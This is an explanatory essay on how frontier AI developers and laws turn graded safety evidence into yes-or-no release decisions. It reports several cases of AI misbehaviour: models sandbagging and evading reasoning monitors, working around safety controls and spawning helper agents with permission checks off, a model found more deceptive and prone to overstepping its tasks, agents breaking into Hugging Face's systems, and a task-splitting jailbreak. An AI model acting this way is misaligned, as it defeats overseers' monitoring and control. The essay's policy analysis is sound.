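# Why frontier AI release decisions stay yes-or-no when the evidence is a matter of degree

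## What a release decision settles and what evidence it rests on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them test each new model before letting outsiders use it, because a model that can help a programmer or a biologist can also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. Nearly all the test results are graded evidence, which supports a conclusion to some degree. Examples are a probability, a score with an error margin, and an expert's partial confidence. The release decision based on this evidence is often a single yes or no.

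Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its model Claude Fable 5.1, contains a typical score. Anthropic put harmful requests to the model in seven languages, and 94.67% of the responses, plus or minus 0.73 points, did not help with the harm. By a deliberately strict count, about one request in nineteen got some help. Fable 5.1 became generally available, meaning that any ordinary customer could use it, on the day the score was published, September 1, 2026. A sister version with looser restrictions stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The decision on the public launch was a plain yes, but what users could do already depended on which version they could access.

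### The choices inside a release

Releasing a model means making all or part of it available to people outside the company that built it. The most important part is the weights, the numbers set during training that turn a user's input into an answer. A developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and offer access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model.

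Publishing a model's weights is the only release choice that cannot be reversed. A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, cap their use, cut them off, repair its defences or shut it down. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Much of the test evidence also stops applying, because tests of the original model are little guide to the versions that strangers make from it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. They also object to framing release as "API or weights", because this merges the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms.

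A developer that keeps a model's weights private still has most of its release decision to make, because it must choose who can use the model. Staged access means opening a model to successive groups of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A trusted access programme gives verified users fewer restrictions than the public.

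The developer also has to choose which tasks to allow. A capability gate leaves some of a model's abilities open to everyone and others only to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for instance, describes one underlying model offered under two names, and organisations must apply for the version with fewer biology and cybersecurity restrictions. These restrictions are safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use or checking accounts. Capability gates rely heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests, answers or the model's internal activity and can block or reroute them.

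A rate limit caps how much a user can do with a model in a given time. Together, the choices about who can use the model, for which tasks and how much set its exposure, or how much use it gets, counted in users, requests or permitted tasks.

The remaining choices concern what happens after release. The developer sets terms of use and can make the release a conditional deployment, which continues or widens only while stated conditions are met. It can also prepare for a rollback, which means withdrawing the release and restoring the previous version. The term "rollback" comes from software engineering, as does "canary release", in which engineers send a change to a small share of users or machines first and compare it with the old version.

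Access to a model is a matter of degree only across many users, tasks and times, because any one user attempting one task at one time either has access or doesn't.

### From internal use to open weights

The idea that release has more than two options predates today's models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the ways of releasing generative systems into six levels, based on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

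| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement; the developer's own staff use the system | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions or parts, over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Simple use through the developer's interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes with limited customisation | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
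| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | BLOOM |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer has less control. Solaiman argues that closed systems concentrate power in a few rich companies, while open ones are hard to police.

The scale combines more than one dimension, though. "Staged" describes a schedule, and a developer can follow a schedule to any of the other levels. Gating, the choice of who gets access, is also separate. Solaiman notes that a developer can gate a hosted model or a download, although people who download the files can pass them on. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days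 after the hosted version opened.

A model's place on the gradient is also a poor guide to how much use it gets, and an "open" model can get less use than a "closed" one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, which depends on whether people have the money and technical means to use it and whether it fits their needs well enough. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it even in a reduced-precision format took eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of at least $200,000 before servers. People with no technical skill, including would-be criminals, can use a closed model through a chat page.

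A trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that holding back parts of the file works badly as a safety measure, because no amount of disclosure allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users couldn't use it at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

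Shevlane's alternative, structured access, is for the developer to keep the model file and let people use the system within limits. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Both are far easier to enforce on the developer's servers than on a user's computer, because the developer can put users into tiers, set quotas, change the rules and retract a capability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, for example, treated keyword extraction as generally safe, prohibited spam, and required case-by-case review of social media posts.

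One objection is that this leaves a company with products to sell deciding who gets access to what. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules, and that giving everyone the file lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it. This reply depends on someone building those institutions, and four years later Toh and Jain were still proposing that regulators take over the job from developers.

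### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. It had trained the model in four sizes, measured in parameters (roughly, the number of weights). In February it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

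*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave OpenAI's reasons for releasing the smaller models first. Larger models tended to write more coherently, and OpenAI feared that people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email or automated abuse on social media. Releasing the models in stages would let OpenAI use findings from a smaller model when deciding about the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) later summarized the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

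OpenAI used the time to give four research institutions early access to the larger models. One of them, Cornell University, studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. OpenAI also monitored online forums for misuse and found some discussion of it but little sign that anyone had acted. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that this monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals. Meanwhile, students elsewhere had replicated the model and one group had published its version, so by the end OpenAI was withholding a model that others could rebuild.

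OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but each version went to everybody at once, as a download that OpenAI could not take back. The release was therefore four yes-or-no decisions in a row, with some evidence arriving between them. Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure rather than structured access, partly because users could modify the models they downloaded, and partly because limiting size is a crude control that makes a model worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks.

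### What a developer knows before launch

The evidence has grown a great deal since 2019. Most of it now falls into five kinds.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide its ability. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and the model behind Fable 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A model that scored 0.79 instead of 0.81 would have had much the same ability. Scores also depend on the version of the test. When Anthropic updated a separate virology quiz, the score of its model Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic also doubted its automatic grading of a third test, on designing DNA fragments, because the grading could fail a workable design and pass one that would never produce a functioning virus.

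In expert trials, specialists work with the model and judge its uplift, the extra ability it gives someone trying to do harm. Anthropic's panel scored uplift from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Averaging the scores would hide this disagreement. The company also ran a planning exercise in which five small teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. These results are striking, but the sample was small.

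Red-teaming also tests a model's safeguards. Hired attackers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and above all for a universal jailbreak, which works across many requests. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got a working attack by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Failure to find a universal jailbreak is evidence only about the hours and methods the testers used, and a patient attacker will have more of both. Successful jailbreaks also vary in severity. Anthropic rates each by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn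 into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, for instance by staying within its permissions. In one such test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and concluded that Astra kept within its authorised scope better than the previous model. This comparison doesn't establish how well a model must do to be released. A clean test also proves less when a model is better at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and finishing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic found its new model unusually able to do both, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

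Early use comes closest to real conditions. Companies monitor their own staff's use of the model and let some customers try it before launch. Anthropic, for example, had early customers run their own tests on the earlier Fable 5. Developers can also use evidence from past use, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with its predecessor on difficult requests drawn from production. But employees and invited firms are mostly not the users anyone is worried about. Rates from early use are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the model will be used after release. Anthropic found its model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with their permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At just under that rate, there would be close to 100 such cases in a million completions and close to 100,000 in a billion.

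However many such results a developer has, it still has to decide how much risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows established safety standards in separating risk analysis from risk evaluation. Risk analysis estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria fixed beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For frontier models the criterion is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance. Once the developer judges that a model has reached the threshold, it must apply the required safeguards. It may have to make that judgement while the estimate is still uncertain. Anthropic wrote of its threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons that it is "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes",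 and it applied the safeguards anyway.

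## How safety frameworks turn graded evidence into a yes or no

Most frontier developers make these judgements under a safety framework, a published policy that names the abilities the company considers most dangerous and sets out what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

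Safety frameworks set out roughly the same sequence of steps. The company tests a model and decides whether it has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards and decides whether they are good enough. Its leaders then approve or refuse the release. At each step people reduce detailed evidence to a verdict, and whoever decides next may rely mostly on that verdict.

### From test scores to a threshold

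OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it would create a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

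An earlier version of the framework also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its actual work. Each remaining level triggers an obligation, so a model just short of High now gets the same result as one far below it.

The procedure starts with automated tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel appointed by OpenAI's leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group also considers how good the tests are, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

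The biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show how much judgement this takes. OpenAI ran four tests for the High threshold and reported two scores for each, the second counting refusals as successes to get an upper bound.

| What the test covers | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
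| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. One of those passes, on hands-on knowledge, depends entirely on counting refusals as successes. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols have become too easy to tell strong models apart, and it is considering retiring both. Astra passed one of the other two tests and failed one. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and said further laboratory studies might change it. High may well be the right label, but readers can't tell from the label alone how close the decision was.

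The pass marks are uncertain too. For both protocol tests, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, based on 19 scientists for the published protocols and 12 for the unpublished ones. With 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score, so a different 12 could easily have produced a different mark.

OpenAI had even less to guide its judgment on the Critical threshold in biology. It ran four tests, three of them new, and found that Astra fell short on all four. In one, Astra had to predict how well variants of a virus shell would package, and its predictions correlated at 0.528 with laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. In another, on which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, its best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for the new tests was difficult and that it had relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside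 experts. It introduced the new tests in the same document as Astra's scores, so it is hard for an outsider to confirm that the thresholds were set before the scores were known.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A model that writes a working attack clearly has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the testers may have asked in the wrong way, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The model may also be deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a quiz of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly.

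### Treating "cannot rule out" as "reached"

Developers therefore need a rule for models that might have reached a threshold. The usual rule is to apply the safeguards required at that threshold unless the company can rule out that the model has reached it.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model near a threshold needed stricter protections, even if nobody had shown that it had crossed the threshold. These protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included stronger classifiers and tighter security for the model's weights.

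An early use came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic explained at the time that it added them because it could no longer clearly rule out that its model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons. It had ruled this out for its previous models, and it hadn't established that Opus 4 could provide such help.

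The rule requires a developer to add safeguards unless tests show that a model is not dangerous, rather than only when tests show that it is. This makes sense if leaving a dangerous model unprotected would do far more harm than adding safeguards to a harmless one. The rule also lets the developer act before slow studies finish. However, the extra safeguards sometimes block legitimate users' work. The rule may also weaken the developer's incentive to find out whether the model is dangerous, since a clear answer could only let it relax safeguards it has already built.

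The rule is still binary because it only changes the point at which safeguards apply. A model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold and one with a 95% chance can get the same treatment. Somebody still has to decide what counts as ruling a danger out, because if any chance were enough to trigger safeguards, every capable model would need the strictest set.

In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". The company runs early-warning tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches one, so that they have time to prepare safeguards. Once a model has reached a level, it can become generally available only if a corporate governance body says yes to its safety case, meaning that the body finds the case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's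 risks are acceptable.

### Whether the safeguards are good enough

OpenAI also makes a second judgement once a model has crossed a threshold. Staff list the ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm and match each one with safeguards. They choose how to measure each safeguard and how well it must work. OpenAI accepts three main kinds of argument about malicious users: that they can't get the model to help, that monitoring will stop them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. The resulting Safeguards Report includes an estimate of the remaining risk.

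The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase to which OpenAI attaches no number. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the phrase would fit any level of danger and so tells readers almost nothing about what High requires. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and of tests for them, but describes these as illustrative and not a checklist. The objection is fair, though a fixed number might give false precision because nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe well. An outsider with the right skills can check whether a model wrote a working attack, but has no comparable way to check whether the remaining risk is small enough.

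This step also allows the most flexibility. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of release, so it can refuse one plan and approve a smaller one. OpenAI's examples of safeguards include rate limits and gradual release to wider groups of users. Because the group assesses a particular deployment of a model, a major change in how people can use the model, such as publishing the weights of a hosted model, may need a fresh assessment.

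The group's recommendation then goes to OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate, who makes the go/no-go decision and can accept any remaining risk. If the group's members disagree, its chair decides what to recommend. The group has no veto, and the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

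OpenAI applied the whole procedure in August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It reached this conclusion on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High in cybersecurity.

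A model can meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many real-world critical systems that are hardened against attack, and turn them into working exploits without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI acted before it had resolved the uncertainty. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and it began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including in training and testing. It estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. By August 18, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. The threshold was only part of the reason. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI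 agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had already paused some training as a result.

Meanwhile, OpenAI tested Astra further. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it had probably seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

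The strongest evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra found a way within 12 hours to gain greater privileges on a hardened operating system.

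Results from Irregular, an outside security laboratory, were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results may still be consistent with OpenAI's, because OpenAI let Astra run for more than a day with up to 64 helper agents, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened".

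OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model met the Critical threshold. This took some interpretation, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the expert trials covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though a company looking for a reason to avoid the label could have cited the word "many" and Irregular's results to argue that the case was unproven.

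By then the label changed little, because OpenAI had been applying its strictest controls since August 7. The more consequential decision in the same announcement was OpenAI's judgment that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. That cleared the way for release, and OpenAI launched the model two days later.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient despite some contrary evidence. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI weighed this against other evidence, including alignment tests on which Astra had beaten its predecessor. Outsiders can't easily repeat the weighing, because OpenAI published only a summary of the Safeguards Report, leaving out details that might help attackers. They also can't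 tell from the verdict how much the monitoring problem counted.

The standard the safeguards had to meet is also unclear. OpenAI's April 2025 framework included no safeguard standard for Critical models. If a model reached that level in cybersecurity, the framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified one. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models got that far. On August 18, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, it still described a revision as forthcoming. It had paused a good deal of work but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

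OpenAI's public account is compatible with two readings. OpenAI may have developed suitable controls and put them in place before resuming work, which is roughly what its framework requires. Or it may have shaped the standard around a model it already had and wanted to release, which is what setting rules in advance should prevent.

The label and the decision to launch were both binary, but OpenAI gave users different levels of access to Astra's abilities, at first reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

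### GPT-6.1 Astra and the alignment tests

Later that month OpenAI made the opposite decision about another model. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

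The shortfall was therefore in how the model behaved. Tests can measure deception as a rate, so here too OpenAI had to turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. Its framework gives little help with where to draw the line, since one accepted argument for a model's safety is that it shows "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI had raised its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face break-in, so GPT-6.1 Astra probably faced a higher bar than models released earlier in the year.

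OpenAI's framework would have allowed a narrower release, but it is less clear that one would have helped. Restricting a model to verified users works well against criminal misuse but less well when the model itself oversteps its instructions, since that can happen to an honest customer with a legitimate task. A smaller release would still have reduced the number of incidents and made them easier to monitor. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so customers would have gained little from early access to a less reliable successor.

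The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's standards can stop a launch even when nobody outside the company knows exactly where they are set. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if refusing to launch a model left it without a competitive one.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still contains capability thresholds but no longer ties each one to a fixed safety level. It recommends that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. At the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

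These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and doesn't promise to meet the recommendations if its competitors ignore them. It argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

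One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that could automate AI research, is unusually precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year of progress were equivalent to making models 9 times larger, a year at double speed would be equivalent to making them 81 times larger, because it would contain two years' growth. Even this threshold requires judgement, since Anthropic would have to decide whether AI or something else, such as more staff or computing power, had caused the acceleration.

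Anthropic judges risk on a regular schedule as well as when it releases a model. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly released models and some that it uses internally. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. The reports can treat risk as a matter of degree, because Anthropic must describe the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next.

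In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examines one such assessment. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was the same, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to their safeguards or alignment training. METR judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

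A rating of "low" risk leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. A model that can't cause a catastrophe and one that could but reliably won't may both deserve the rating, but it will remain accurate much longer for the second. If confidence rests mainly on a model's limited ability, the next model may undo it. Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to rely heavily on a model's limits while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for further evidence, including evidence that models aren't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

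METR's review also shows that the result depends on which question is asked. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, failing to rule out a dangerous ability is enough to trigger safeguards. METR thought the risk of catastrophe was low even though it found that Anthropic had failed to rule out misalignment. Both can be true because a misaligned model's abilities and access limit the damage it can do. But a reader who saw only the overall rating wouldn't learn that one of the main lines of defence was unproven.

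### Why keep thresholds at all

The main argument for thresholds is that they commit a company to a definition of danger before it knows which models will meet it. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent a great deal of money and has customers waiting, so it has a strong incentive to judge the risk acceptable.

Astra is the best example of a threshold working. OpenAI published its definition of Critical cybersecurity ability almost sixteen months before first applying it, so when it described its browser and operating-system trials, outsiders could compare the results with the definition and argue about words like "many". OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. A general promise to balance risks against benefits would have been harder to check and probably easier to satisfy. Thresholds also help OpenAI plan, because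 it starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross one, without waiting for a formal finding.

It is more doubtful that safety frameworks are hard to loosen. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In the February 2026 version, it dropped its commitment to keep the risks from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on in important decisions. GovAI was more favourable, arguing that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

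OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a record of what has changed. These rules let both companies change their thresholds but require them to disclose the changes, which is a real constraint, though a weaker one than the word "threshold" suggests.

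The argument for setting rules in advance is stronger for capability thresholds than for safeguards. Testers can watch whether a model "finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help." Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk depends on how comfortable somebody is with the risk that remains, and a company's idea of what is sufficient can change over the years while the wording stays the same.

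Developers are now trying to make that judgement easier to inspect by writing out the argument behind it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case like those in other safety-critical industries, but doubted that developers could yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A written case can preserve the margins and disagreements that a label such as High leaves out. Somebody must still decide whether the case is good enough, but under OpenAI's proposal they would decide earlier, while the company can still stop the training.

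## Why companies and governments keep a single release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic give different users different levels of access to the same model, yet each company makes one formal decision about whether to launch it. Six causes could explain this: law, the irreversibility of publishing weights, competition, the cost of running several tiers of access, accountability and credibility. Only the first two are well documented. Legislation specifies which events trigger a developer's duties, and developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. There is good evidence that the other four pressures exist, but much less that they lead companies to prefer a single decision.

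### Laws that take effect at launch

Legislators need an event to trigger a developer's duties, and they have mostly chosen a model's first release to outsiders. California's SB 53, enacted on September 29, 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the copy in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

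Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Letting 20 firms use a model in their business therefore counts as deployment, and so does publishing its weights. A developer that starts with those 20 firms and reaches 100 million people a year later must publish a report when it starts, but wider access doesn't by itself require another. A new report is due only if the developer has substantially modified the model, and each large developer's own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial.

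SB 53's trigger is binary, but the law doesn't force a company into an all-or-nothing release. It allows developers to use several tiers of capability threshold and to open a model gradually. It may slightly reduce the work of a gradual release, because one report can cover every stage. The drawback is that a company doesn't have to explain its decision when it widens access. Some other duties don't depend on a launch. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, by default every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

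New York came closer to putting a yes-or-no release rule into law. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A court would have had to reach a verdict based on an estimate of risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

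The governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the new text drops the ban. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same definition of deployment and trigger for reports as SB 53. The maximum penalties fall to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but it covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts and requires no judgement about any model.

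The European Union (EU) asks for a more explicit decision. Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter must assess whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they decide whether to continue developing it, put it on the market or use it. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, so here too the main paperwork is due before customers can use the model.

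Yet the same chapter lists staged access among the possible safeguards. As under OpenAI's framework, a company can scale back a release plan that looks too risky and assess it again, so the yes-or-no decision can apply to a plan as gradual as the company likes.

The Code also allows for uncertainty in the assessment. Companies may express risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies must add a safety margin for weak testing, later gains in the model's ability and safeguards that users get around, but found that developers often leave it out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the Californian and the EU rules, does refer to "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI's example is its "cannot rule out" rule, which makes the threshold more cautious by an unspecified amount.

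Companies' duties under European rules continue after launch. OpenAI has committed to updating its report on a model if something seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk, such as a grave incident or a new integration that makes the model more dangerous. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether an update is due. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, including by recalling a model.

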